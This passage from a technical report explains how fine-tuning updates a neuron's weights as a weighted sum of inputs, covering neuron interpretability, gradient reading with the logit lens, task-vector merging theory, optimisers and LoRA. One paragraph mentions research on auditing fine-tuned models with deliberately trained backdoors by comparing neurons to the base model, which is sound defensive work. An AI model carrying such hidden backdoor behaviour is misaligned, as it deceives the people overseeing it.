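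Another limit is that Δw_k is only the change in a neuron's weights, while its output after training depends on w_k + Δw_k. An update that changes one neuron's activation on an input can therefore leave another's unchanged. Suppose neuron 1 in the example feeds a ReLU and receives the new input (1, 0, 0), on which the update raises its output by 0.2. If its pretrained weights were (2, 0, 1), its output goes from 2 to 2.2 and the ReLU passes on the whole increase. If they were (−1, 0, 2), its output goes from −1 to −0.8 and the ReLU returns zero before and after training.

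### Whether a neuron is a meaningful unit

Reading Δw_k as a change in meaning assumes that the neuron has a recognisable role, and the formula gives no reason to think it does. Any combination of neurons also changes by a weighted sum of the same inputs. If the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 in the example are added together, the weights of their sum change by 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2. Single neurons in an up-projection are special only because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which doesn't happen in a query or key layer.

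This debate is about neurons in the narrower sense, the hidden units of an MLP. For several years, most interpretability researchers considered them a poor unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features.

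In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputed this explanation, which he had helped to propose. He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. He argues that most other apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's role branches out during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

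ReLU neurons partly fit this account. Only inputs that already activate a neuron can change it, so its role tends to spread from what it already responds to. But an unrelated input that activates the neuron changes it in the same way, so this mechanism does not rule out arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". It estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He cautions that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500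 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model is the same, better tools or a looser criterion must account for most of the increase.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that explanations of individual neurons can ever be shown to be complete.

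Some newer tests depend less on deciding what counts as one concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. But in *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still treat polysemantic neurons as widespread and design their method around them.

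Model size may be a separate difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that each token needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so each token needed more neurons in total.

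Part of the disagreement arises because researchers studied different properties of neurons. Older work mostly examined which inputs activate a neuron. This depends on the neuron's weights in the up-projection and any gate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) instead examines what each neuron contributes to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the token "John" in two contexts with little in common: the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

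Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Neurons could still respond to many unrelated inputs. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

These findings are about the complete weights of trained models, and a neuron can be readable even when its update is not. The closest evidence on updates comes from a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. Some of the test models had deliberately trained backdoors. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that comparing neurons helps an auditor find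 hidden behaviours. If so, the pretrained weights are often the best guide to what a neuron's update does.

### Reading the shared vectors instead

Another approach is to read the few vectors that all the neurons' updates share, as *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) did for the gradients of language models. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 hidden units, but the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" has six tokens, so its gradient for an MLP matrix is a sum of only six outer products.

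Others had already used the low rank of gradients. In 2021 Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced MEND, a method for editing facts in a model. The gradient from a single input has rank one, so MEND works with its two factors instead of the full matrix. Katz and colleagues extended this observation to sequences and used it for interpretability.

For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient of a linear layer is

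Σ_i g_i x_iᵀ, with i running from 1 to n.

A sum of n matrices of rank one has rank at most n. The rank is lower than n if the inputs or the output gradients are linearly dependent. The last MLP is a special case because the researchers computed the loss only from the prediction after the final token. No attention layer follows that MLP, so its outputs at earlier positions cannot affect the prediction. The output gradients at those positions are zero, so the sum has rank one.

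To check this, the researchers drew 100 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements paired with false replacement answers, and computed one gradient per prompt in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In every layer except the last, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens in more than 98.5% of cases. The upper bound follows from algebra, but the test shows that the vectors in the sum are almost always independent.

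### Turning vectors into words

To interpret the vectors, Katz and colleagues used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a vector from inside the model as though it were the output of the last block and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector must have the same width as those that pass between blocks, which is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium.

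In the up-projection, the inputs x_i have this width and the output gradients are four times as wide. In the down-projection, the widths are reversed. The researchers therefore interpret the up-projection's gradient using its inputs and the down-projection's using its output gradients.

They use the word "neuron" for both matrices, but in the down-projection it means a column, which is the output direction of one hidden unit. If a_i is the down-projection's input at token i, one gradient step changes column j by

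−η Σ_i a_(i,j) g_i.

Here the coefficient is the hidden unit's activation a_(i,j), and the vector is the output gradient. A row of the same matrix, which is what this report calls a neuron elsewhere, still changes by a weighted sum of the inputs a_i.

### Imprint and shift

If the model takes one step on a single token and the layer then receives the same input x again, the layer's output changes by ΔWx = −η‖x‖² g, where ‖x‖² is the squared length of x. Katz and colleagues describe the effect on an MLP as "imprint and shift".

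The imprint is the change in the up-projection. It adds a positive or negative multiple of the input x to each neuron's weights, with a separate coefficient for each neuron, so a similar input later activates some neurons more and others less.

The shift is the change in the down-projection. If a hidden unit has activation 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient at the layer's output is (1, −2), the unit's column changes by −0.1 × 2 × (1, −2) = (−0.2, 0.4). The unit adds its activation times its column to the output, so on the same input its contribution changes by 2 × (−0.2, 0.4) = (−0.4, 0.8). With activation −2, the column changes by (0.2, −0.4), and multiplying by −2 gives the same change in contribution. The update to each active unit's column therefore moves the output against the gradient, whatever the sign of the activation.

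The direction of the shift is easiest to see at the top of the network. A language model assigns each token k in its vocabulary a probability p_k. For the standard loss, and ignoring normalisation layers, the gradient there is a weighted sum of token embeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each token. The weight is p_k for every token except the target, for which it is p_k − 1. If the model gives the target a probability of 1%, the target's weight is −0.99 and the other weights add up to 0.99. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, the step adds the target's embedding. Connections that bypass each block carry this gradient back unchanged to every earlier MLP.

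Katz and colleagues emphasise the target because its weight is the largest. But when the model is confident in its old answer, the step removes nearly as much of that answer's embedding as it adds of the target's. In one example, they changed the completion of "Pikachu is a type of" to "music". In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, "Pokémon" scored highest and "music" lowest in the final token's gradient, so subtracting that gradient weakens "Pokémon" and strengthens "music".

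### What the gradients contained

The table shows layer 14 of GPT-2 medium for the Messi prompt. The model originally completed this prompt with "Barcelona", and the researchers edited the model to answer "Paris". For output gradients, the table lists the lowest-scoring tokens because a gradient step promotes them.

| Prompt token (Katz and colleagues) | Up-projection input: highest tokens | Down-projection output gradient: lowest tokens | Length of output gradient |
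|---|---|---|---|
| L | the | Paris, ienne | 0.029 |
| ion | fall, fish, wood | France, ée | 0.035 |
| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | Libyan, Libya, France | 0.067 |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | vu, igmat, tain | 0.165 |
| plays | football, golf | Paris, hotels | 0.026 |
| for | Team, a | Paris, Copenhagen | 0.165 |

The row for "for" matches the theory well. The up-projection gains or loses copies of a vector that decodes to "team" under the lens, and the down-projection moves towards "Paris". The output gradient for "Messi" has just as large a norm, but the tokens it decodes to have no obvious connection with the edit, so one of the two largest terms in this update can't be interpreted with this method.

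The lens also produces tokens for vectors with no content. The zero vector gives "the" and "and" as high-scoring tokens, and the shortest columns of the down-projection's gradient gave the same tokens. A list of tokens is therefore informative only alongside the vector's length. The longest columns, by contrast, pointed almost exactly along the output gradient for the token "for".

In GPT-2 XL, most tokens had output gradients close to zero. The largest gradients were at the tokens of the sentence's subject in the first layers and at the final token about a quarter to halfway through the network. When the final token's gradient was read with the logit lens, the target was consistently among the lowest-scoring tokens. The results were harder to interpret in early layers, where the logit lens is also less reliable for ordinary activations.

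### An edit without a backward pass

If the shift mostly adds the target's embedding, it should be possible to edit a model without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 examples from CounterFact. For each example, they ran the prompt once, recorded a, the last token's input to one down-projection matrix, and added a multiple of the outer product eaᵀ to that matrix, where e is the target token's embedding.

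This "forward pass shifting" changed the answer to the given prompt about as reliably as MEND and two other leading editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. It was worse than ROME at extending the change to paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged. The researchers warn that such tests can fail to distinguish editing a fact from pushing the output towards a word.

The experiment shows that the shift is enough to change an answer. It provides no evidence about the imprint, because the up-projection is unchanged. It also does not show how much of an ordinary fine-tuning update consists of target embeddings, since the researchers built this update from a target embedding.

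### One prompt compared with a fine-tuning run

Looking at one step on one prompt shows the individual terms of the sum before others are added. In a full run, terms from different prompts accumulate in the same matrix. The imprint argument covers one token at a time, but when tokens have overlapping inputs, the term from one also affects the neurons' responses to the others. In the two-input example, the contributions of x1 and x2 to neuron 1's response to x2 cancelled, so that response did not change.

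The rank bound also becomes uninformative as prompts accumulate. In GPT-2 medium, the input to an up-projection has 1,024 dimensions, and the gradient from a six-token prompt spans at most 6 of them. After 171 such prompts, the bound exceeds 1,024 and no longer excludes anything. Ordinary language-model training also computes a loss at every position of a text, so the last MLP's gradient no longer has rank one.

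The coefficients also change during training. As the target's probability rises from 1% to 90%, the magnitude of its embedding's weight in the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1. An example that the model learns quickly therefore makes most of its contribution to the update in the first few steps, and its total contribution depends on what the model had already learned when the example appeared.

Katz and colleagues used plain gradient descent, one prompt at a time, and examined only MLP layers. They note that optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which changes both its rank and the weight of each term.

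## 2022 to 2025: from one gradient step to a whole fine-tuning run

In the exact sum, every use of a sample adds a term with a slightly different input vector. If a layer receives one vector per image, ten passes through 5,000 images produce 50,000 terms.

A shorter sum with one vector per sample would be more useful:

Δw_k ≈ Σ_n β_(k,n) x_n.

The index n runs over samples, x_n is one fixed input for sample n, and β_(k,n) is the sum of that sample's coefficients over all the steps that used it. People who merge models need to know what inputs the finished expert's layers receive, but the exact sum contains inputs from every intermediate version of the model.

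The shorter sum is exact for a layer that receives the data directly, because those inputs never change. In later layers, input drift, the change in a sample's layer input during fine-tuning, causes an error. For example, suppose a sample enters a layer as (1, 0, 1) with coefficient 0.2 and later as (1, 0.2, 1) with coefficient −0.1. The neuron's weights change by (0.1, −0.02, 0.1), but using the later input for both terms gives (0.1, 0.02, 0.1). Drift matters most when a sample's coefficients cancel. If the later coefficient were −0.2, the shorter sum would be zero, while the true change would be (0, −0.04, 0).

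### One full-batch step

The shorter sum is also exact when training consists of a single step. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, built a theory of task arithmetic on this case. They assume full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, so one epoch (one pass through the data) is one step. After it, the task vector is exactly −η times the gradient of the average loss at the pretrained weights. For one neuron and N samples, this means

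Δw_k = −(η/N) Σ_n g_(k,n) x_n,

where all the inputs and output gradients come from the pretrained model.

The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, so adding one-step task vectors with a scaling factor α gives the same model as one step of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate αη. Both methods therefore produce the same interference between tasks, which joint training can correct at the next step but task arithmetic cannot.

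From the second step on, each expert computes its gradient at its own weights, which differ from those of a jointly trained model. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gap between the two models is proportional to η², apart from smaller terms. The gap depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights.

The one-weight example with the loss (w − 3)² shows where the η² comes from. Starting at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.4 and the second adds only 0.32 because the gradient has shrunk. The total is 0.72, which is 0.08 less than twice the first step. With half the learning rate, two steps add 0.38, which is 0.02 less than twice the first step, so halving η cuts the difference to a quarter.

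*Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that, because of the same effect, scaling a finished task vector is not equivalent to training with a lower learning rate. Multiplying either the task vector or the learning rate by λ multiplies the accumulated gradient by λ, but the second-order corrections are multiplied by λ in the first case and λ² in the second. In the example, halving the two-step task vector gives 0.36, whereas training at half the learning rate gives 0.38.

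Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the η² term for feed-forward networks, but it is too loose to show that the term is small in practice. For ReLU networks, the bound contains the cube of the product of the layers' largest singular values. With twelve layers and a largest singular value of 2 in each, that factor is about 70 billion. The ReLU proof also sets the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights to zero, which is wrong for networks with more than one layer. For example, the output w₂w₁x has the mixed second derivative x with respect to w₁ and w₂. The η² scaling does not depend on this bound.

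### How much the first epoch determines

On seven image-classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that merging experts after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging fully trained experts. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the gradient norms summed over training. Gradients from the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

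Crisostomi, who co-wrote the paper, gives lower figures in the thesis. The cosine between the first epoch's gradient and the running total exceeds 0.8 at epoch 2 and stays above 0.6 through epoch 10. These cosines are high partly because the running total includes the first epoch. Two equally long updates at right angles to each other would give 0.71 at epoch 2. If the first epoch's update were twice as long as each of the nine later ones, and all ten were at right angles to each other, the cosine at epoch 10 would be 0.55. The thesis figures are therefore weak evidence that later epochs continue in the same direction.

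The merging result is useful, but it doesn't confirm the theory. An ordinary epoch consists of many mini-batch steps, for which the equality is no longer exact. Experts that train for less time also stay closer to the pretrained weights, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' weight disentanglement could also explain why they merge well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover mini-batch noise or optimisers such as Adam. Crisostomi describes the extension to momentum, Adam and AdamW as an open problem, because these methods break the cancellations in the proof.

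The best stopping point for experts may also depend on the model and merging method. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, merged experts at several points during fine-tuning. Their method's lead over other methods was largest early in fine-tuning on the image model ViT-B/16, but was still large at the end on the language model T5-Base.

### Using one fixed input per sample

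Cheng and colleagues justify the shorter sum for runs of any length. They first bound how far a sample's input can drift, then calculate how much error that drift can cause in Δw_k.

Their input-consistency lemma concerns the layers before the one under study. If the gradient for these layers' weights is never longer than G, gradient descent moves the weights at most G(η_(q+1) + … + η_p) between steps q and p. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a change in these weights moves the later layer's input at most C times as far, which is called a Lipschitz condition. If x_n^(t) is the input from sample n after t steps, then

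‖x_n^(p) − x_n^(q)‖ ≤ C G (η_(q+1) + … + η_p).

Their proposition uses the input at the end of training, x_n^(T), as the fixed vector. The proof writes each earlier input as x_n^(T) plus a difference. The x_n^(T) parts add up to the shorter sum, with β_(k,n) equal to the sum of −η_t g_(k,n) over all steps. The differences make up the error. If no output gradient of the neuron is larger than Γ in absolute value, the lemma gives

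‖Δw_k − Σ_n β_(k,n) x_n^(T)‖ ≤ N C G Γ Σ_t Σ_(i≥t) η_t η_i.

The double sum multiplies each step's learning rate by the total of the learning rates from that step onwards, because this total limits how far the input can still drift.

### How large the error can be

With a constant learning rate, the double sum is η²T(T + 1)/2, or roughly η²T²/2. For η = 10⁻⁵ and 2,000 steps, it is about 0.0002.

That looks tiny, but the update itself is also small. If no input is longer than R, the same assumptions limit the length of Δw_k to NΓRηT. Dividing the error bound by this limit gives approximately

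C G η T / (2R).

By the lemma, an input can drift by at most CGηT over the whole run. The ratio is therefore half this bound divided by the input length R, so it grows with ηT rather than η²T². In the numerical example, the ratio is 0.01 × CG/R. The proof gives no values for C and G, so we can't tell from it whether the ratio is 1% or 100%.

Lowering the learning rate helps only if it also reduces ηT. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves both bounds almost unchanged. The actual relative error can also exceed the ratio when many terms cancel, because Δw_k is then much shorter than its upper bound.

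One could also use the pretrained model's inputs as the fixed vectors, and the same proof would then give η²T(T − 1)/2 for the double sum. If the largest gradients come early, as Zhou and colleagues found, these inputs may even give a better approximation. For merging, however, the final inputs are the relevant ones, because the expert's layers receive them in use.

### How far inputs drift in practice

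To check the lemma, Cheng and colleagues compared layer inputs in a pretrained image model, the CLIP version of ViT-B/32, with those in its fine-tuned experts. For each sample, they measured the change in direction as one minus the cosine between the two inputs. The change was below 0.4 in most layers, which they describe as high consistency.

A value of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. Two vectors of equal length at that angle are 89% of their length apart. A threshold of 0.4 therefore allows far too much drift to establish that inputs are nearly constant. Inputs to many layers may have drifted much less, since 0.4 is only an upper limit. At 0.05, for example, the angle would be 18 degrees.

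The cosine between inputs from different images in the same layer would be a useful baseline. If all of a layer's inputs share a large common component, the inputs from two unrelated images could also have a cosine of 0.6. A sample's early input would then be no more similar to its final input than to another image's input.

The overall statistics of the inputs may be more stable than the individual input vectors. Hameed and colleagues found that the input covariance of ViT-B/16 layers stayed approximately constant during fine-tuning, which would be enough for methods that need only the covariance.

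### What optimisers do to the sum

Crisostomi notes that, in practice, task vectors come from mini-batch training with optimisers such as Adam and AdamW. The exact sum already allows for mini-batches and changing learning rates. Other common techniques can change the coefficients, move the update outside the span of the inputs, or both.

The table shows one step of several methods on the earlier two-input example, with x1 = (1, 0, 1), x2 = (0, 1, 1) and a step size of 0.1. The input (1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to both training inputs, so the response to it changes only if the update leaves their span. The numbers are calculated from the update rules, not measured on trained models.

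| Method | Change in neuron 1's weights | Change in its response to (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| Clipping that halves the gradient | (0.1, −0.05, 0.05) | 0 |
| Weight decay with λ = 0.1, from weights (2, 0, 1) | (0.18, −0.1, 0.09) | −0.01 |
| Muon | (0.076, −0.064, 0.012) | 0 |
| Adam | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| LoRA with A₀ = (1, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 |

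### Momentum, clipping and weight decay

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of gradients, multiplying the old total by a factor such as 0.9 at each step before adding the new gradient. Each gradient therefore contributes to the current update and every later one, with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10 over a long run. Gradients from the last few steps count for less because training ends after only a few of these contributions.

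Momentum keeps a running total of gradients, which is still a weighted sum of layer inputs, so the update stays in the input span. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2017) stated this for mini-batch gradient descent with or without momentum. Momentum can, however, raise the rank of a single update. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) bounds the rank of a plain gradient step by the batch size, and the rank of a momentum update after t steps by t times the batch size.

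Gradient clipping limits the size of a step, usually by scaling down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. This shrinks all coefficients from that step by the same factor, so the update stays in the span. A sample's coefficient then also depends on the other samples in its batch, because they affect the gradient's length. Clipping each entry separately can move the update outside the span. For example, neuron 1's change would leave the span if limiting every entry to 0.1 in size turned it into (0.1, −0.1, 0.1).

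Because weight decay gradually shrinks the pretrained weights, the total change for neuron k at a constant learning rate is

Δw_k = −(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ) w_k + a weighted sum of inputs,

where w_k is the neuron's pretrained weights and the superscript T is the number of steps. In the earlier example of a 2,000-step run, the first term is only 0.2% of the pretrained weights, but it may still be a noticeable part of the update. If fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights by only 1% of their length, the decay term is a fifth as long as the whole change. Anyone who knows the training settings and has the pretrained weights can calculate this term and remove it.

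### Muon

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, takes a layer's momentum matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to approximately one. *Extra-Merge* (2026) calls the resulting updates orthogonal. The right singular vectors don't change, and they lie in the span of the momentum matrix's rows. Since those rows lie in the input span, the update's rows do too.

Muon changes the coefficients more than momentum or clipping does. Making the singular values equal amounts to multiplying the momentum matrix on the left by another matrix, which mixes the rows of different neurons. In the two-input example, neuron 2 changes by −0.1·x1 under plain gradient descent, but by −0.030·x1 − 0.051·x2 under Muon, even though its output gradient on x2 was zero. A non-zero coefficient under Muon is therefore not evidence that changing the neuron's output on that input would have reduced the loss.

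Muon also gives weak and strong directions of the momentum matrix equal weight, so a direction that few training inputs share can affect a step as much as one that most of them share. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) studies how this affects merging, and predicts from theory that experts trained with Muon will merge better. The experiments combine Muon with ordinary fine-tuning, with fine-tuning of a model's linear approximation, and with a penalty that pushes the columns of ΔW towards orthogonality. This separates the effect of the optimiser from that of the other techniques.

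### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). At each step it changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam first corrects them for this. At the first step, the corrected averages equal the gradient and its square. Every weight with a non-zero gradient then moves by approximately η, in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign.

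Neuron 1 in the example has the gradient −2·x1 + x2 = (−2, 1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, Adam changes its weights by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). No weighted sum of x1 and x2 equals this vector. On the input (1, 1, −1), the neuron's output changes by 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.1, although plain gradient descent would leave it unchanged. Neuron 2 has the gradient (1, 0, 1) and changes by (−0.1, 0, −0.1), which is still a multiple of x1.

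Over a whole run without weight decay, the change is

Δw_k = −η Σ_t D_(k,t) m_(k,t),

where m_(k,t) is the average gradient for neuron k and D_(k,t) is a diagonal matrix of scale factors, one for each weight. The average gradient lies in the input span, but D stretches each coordinate by a different amount. In effect, an input no longer has one coefficient per neuron but one per weight.

This difference attracted attention in 2017, when researchers tried to explain why Adam sometimes performed worse than gradient descent on new data. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) compared adaptive methods such as Adam with gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then identified the departure from the input span as one possible cause. Their alternative to Adam preserves the direction of the average gradient by using one scale factor for all the weights of a neuron.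 It also fixes the length of each neuron's weight vector, so a fine-tuning update would contain a multiple of the pretrained weights, much as with weight decay.

An update can stay in the span of the data even when the optimizer rescales the gradient. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) places gradient descent, Newton's method and full-matrix Adagrad among the methods that stay in this span. Full-matrix Adagrad rescales the gradient along directions computed from past gradients. The common diagonal methods instead rescale it along the coordinate axes, which generally have no special relation to the data.

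Adam preserves some of the original structure. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, the corresponding weight's gradient is always zero, so Adam leaves that weight unchanged. Adam's step also tends to point in a similar direction to the plain gradient step. In the example, the two updates for neuron 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.94. For a long gradient vector whose entries follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine similarity at the first step would be about 0.80.

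When a large dataset's inputs span the whole space, every update lies in their span, but Adam still changes how strongly the update acts on each direction. It enlarges entries with small gradients, which can give more weight to directions in which the inputs vary little. Adam can also increase the rank of an update. *Bi-Phase Training* notes that with Adam, the batch size alone no longer limits this rank.

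One could measure these effects by recording a layer's inputs and gradients during an Adam run. From these, one could compute both the actual ΔW and the weighted sum that plain gradient steps would have produced with the same inputs and gradients. Comparing the row spans and strongest input directions of the two matrices would show how much information about the inputs Adam preserves.

### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the cost of fine-tuning by keeping W fixed and training two small matrices whose product is the weight change:

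ΔW = BA.

Here B is a trained matrix, not the matrix of coefficients in ΔW = BX. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-16 adapter has an A with 16 rows and a B with 16 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training usually starts with random values A₀ in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero at first.

The chain rule gives the first training step. The gradient for B is g(A₀x)ᵀ, and the gradient for A is Bᵀgxᵀ, which is zero because B is zero. After one plain gradient step, B is −ηgxᵀA₀ᵀ and A is still A₀. Their product is

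ΔW = −η g xᵀA₀ᵀA₀.

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηgxᵀ. LoRA replaces the input x in this update with A₀ᵀA₀x, a combination of the random rows of A₀. The weights of neuron k change by −ηg_k times this vector, the same multiple as in full fine-tuning.

In the two-input example, let A₀ be the single row (1, 1, 0). Both x1 and x2 have a dot product of 1 with it, so LoRA replaces both with (1, 1, 0), and the weights no longer show that there were two different inputs. Neuron 1 changes by 0.2·(1, 1, 0) − 0.1·(1, 1, 0) = (0.1, 0.1, 0), which raises its response to (1, 1, −1) by 0.2.

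At rank 16 with 4,096 input coordinates, the vector A₀ᵀA₀x has a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with x, so after one step an adapter's rows look almost nothing like the training inputs. The layer's behaviour retains more of the original structure. On a new input x′, the output changes by −ηg times (A₀x) · (A₀x′), which is the dot product of the two inputs after compression to 16 coordinates. If A₀'s random values are suitably scaled, this compressed dot product equals x · x′ on average, with a typical error of about 0.25 for two orthogonal inputs of length one.

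Once B is no longer zero, A begins to change as well. Under plain gradient descent, each row of A changes by an exact weighted sum of the inputs x, because A is itself a linear layer that receives x. If A₁ is the total change in A, then

ΔW = BA₀ + BA₁.

The rows of BA₁ lie in the input span, while those of BA₀ lie in the span of the random starting rows. Early in training with plain gradient descent, BA₀ is the larger term because A's gradient is proportional to B, which is still small. A moves sooner with Adam, which largely cancels the effect of gradient size. With common settings, A's weights move by about three quarters of the full step size at the second step, however small their gradients are.

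Subtracting A₀ from the final A would recover the part that comes from the inputs, but A₀'s random values cannot be calculated from an adapter's two final matrices. Experts that start from different random values also have different BA₀ terms, even if they train on similar inputs. This may be part of the reason LoRA experts are less well aligned with one another than fully fine-tuned ones, a finding by George Stoica and colleagues that Hameed's group cites. Trained adapters still seem to keep useful information about their inputs, since Hameed and colleagues' merging method, which estimates input covariance from ΔW, outperformed its competitors in four of five tests with rank-16 adapters.

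## 2025: merging models by treating task vectors as stand-ins for inputs

Cheng and colleagues wanted to reduce the interference between merged experts without task data. To do this, they showed that a neuron's update is approximately a weighted sum of fixed inputs. Their method, WUDI-Merging (from "Whoever started the interference shoUld enD It"), uses the rows of each expert's ΔW in place of the missing inputs.

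### From unknown inputs to a loss

For one linear layer, let ΔW_i be the weight change of expert i and ΔW_m the weight change of the merged model. On an input x from task i, the merged model's layer output differs from the expert's by D_i x, where D_i = ΔW_m − ΔW_i. The interference for task i is the average of ‖D_i x‖² over that task's inputs, so computing it requires those inputs even though D_i depends only on weights.

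To get around this, Cheng and colleagues write each input as a combination of the expert's own weight changes plus an error:

x = Σ_k a_k Δw_k + ε.

Here Δw_k is row k of ΔW_i, the a_k are numbers that depend on x, and ε is the part of x that the rows cannot reproduce. Multiplying by D_i gives D_i x = Σ_k a_k D_iΔw_k + D_iε. The triangle inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then give

‖D_i x‖² ≤ (1 + Σ_k a_k²)(Σ_k ‖D_iΔw_k‖² + ‖D_iε‖²).

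The vectors D_iΔw_k are the columns of the matrix D_iΔW_iᵀ, so the sum of their squared lengths is ‖D_iΔW_iᵀ‖². The last term is at most ‖D_i‖²‖ε‖². Averaging over the task's inputs produces the bound

average of ‖D_i x‖² ≤ ω₁‖D_iΔW_iᵀ‖² + ω₂‖D_i‖²,

where ω₁ is the average of 1 + Σ_k a_k² and ω₂ is the average of the same quantity times ‖ε‖².

The bound can be very loose. In the two-input example, the weight changes were Δw_1 = (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) and Δw_2 = (−0.1, 0, −0.1). Weighted sums of these changes reproduce both inputs exactly, since x1 = −10·Δw_2 and x2 = −10·Δw_1 − 20·Δw_2. The coefficients are large because the weight changes are small, so ω₁ is also large. It is the average of 101 and 501, which is 301. If the merged layer differs from the expert by 1 in the first weight of neuron 1, the interference is 0.5 and the bound is about 15.

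The constants ω₁ and ω₂ depend on the unknown inputs, so the method has to do without them. Cheng and colleagues drop the second term and divide each task's first term by ‖ΔW_i‖², reasoning that larger updates tolerate larger deviations. The bound itself supplies another reason. Doubling ΔW_i halves the coefficients a_k needed to reproduce an input, which reduces ω₁ to roughly a quarter, and dividing by ‖ΔW_i‖² has the same effect. The final loss for a layer is

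L = Σ_i ‖(ΔW_m − ΔW_i)ΔW_iᵀ‖² / ‖ΔW_i‖².

In effect, the loss treats every row of ΔW_i as an input from task i and penalises the merged layer when its output for that input differs from expert i's. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose weights changed by (2, 1) in expert A and by (1, 2) in expert B. Each update has a dot product of 5 with itself. Their sum, (3, 3), has a dot product of 9 with each, because it counts their shared direction twice. The loss is zero at (5/3, 5/3), which has a dot product of 5 with each update.

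### Minimising the loss

The algorithm handles one linear layer at a time:

1. Set ΔW_m to the sum of the experts' weight changes.
2. Take 300 steps on the loss L with Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.
3. Add the resulting ΔW_m to the pretrained weights.

Unlike task arithmetic, WUDI-Merging doesn't need a tuned scaling factor, since a factor of 1 was close to the best value for all three image models Cheng and colleagues tested. Accuracy typically stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps.

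The loss also has an exact solution if one restores the second term of the bound with a chosen constant ω in place of the unknown ratio ω₂/ω₁. Write C_i = (ΔW_iᵀΔW_i + ωI)/‖ΔW_i‖², where I is the identity matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

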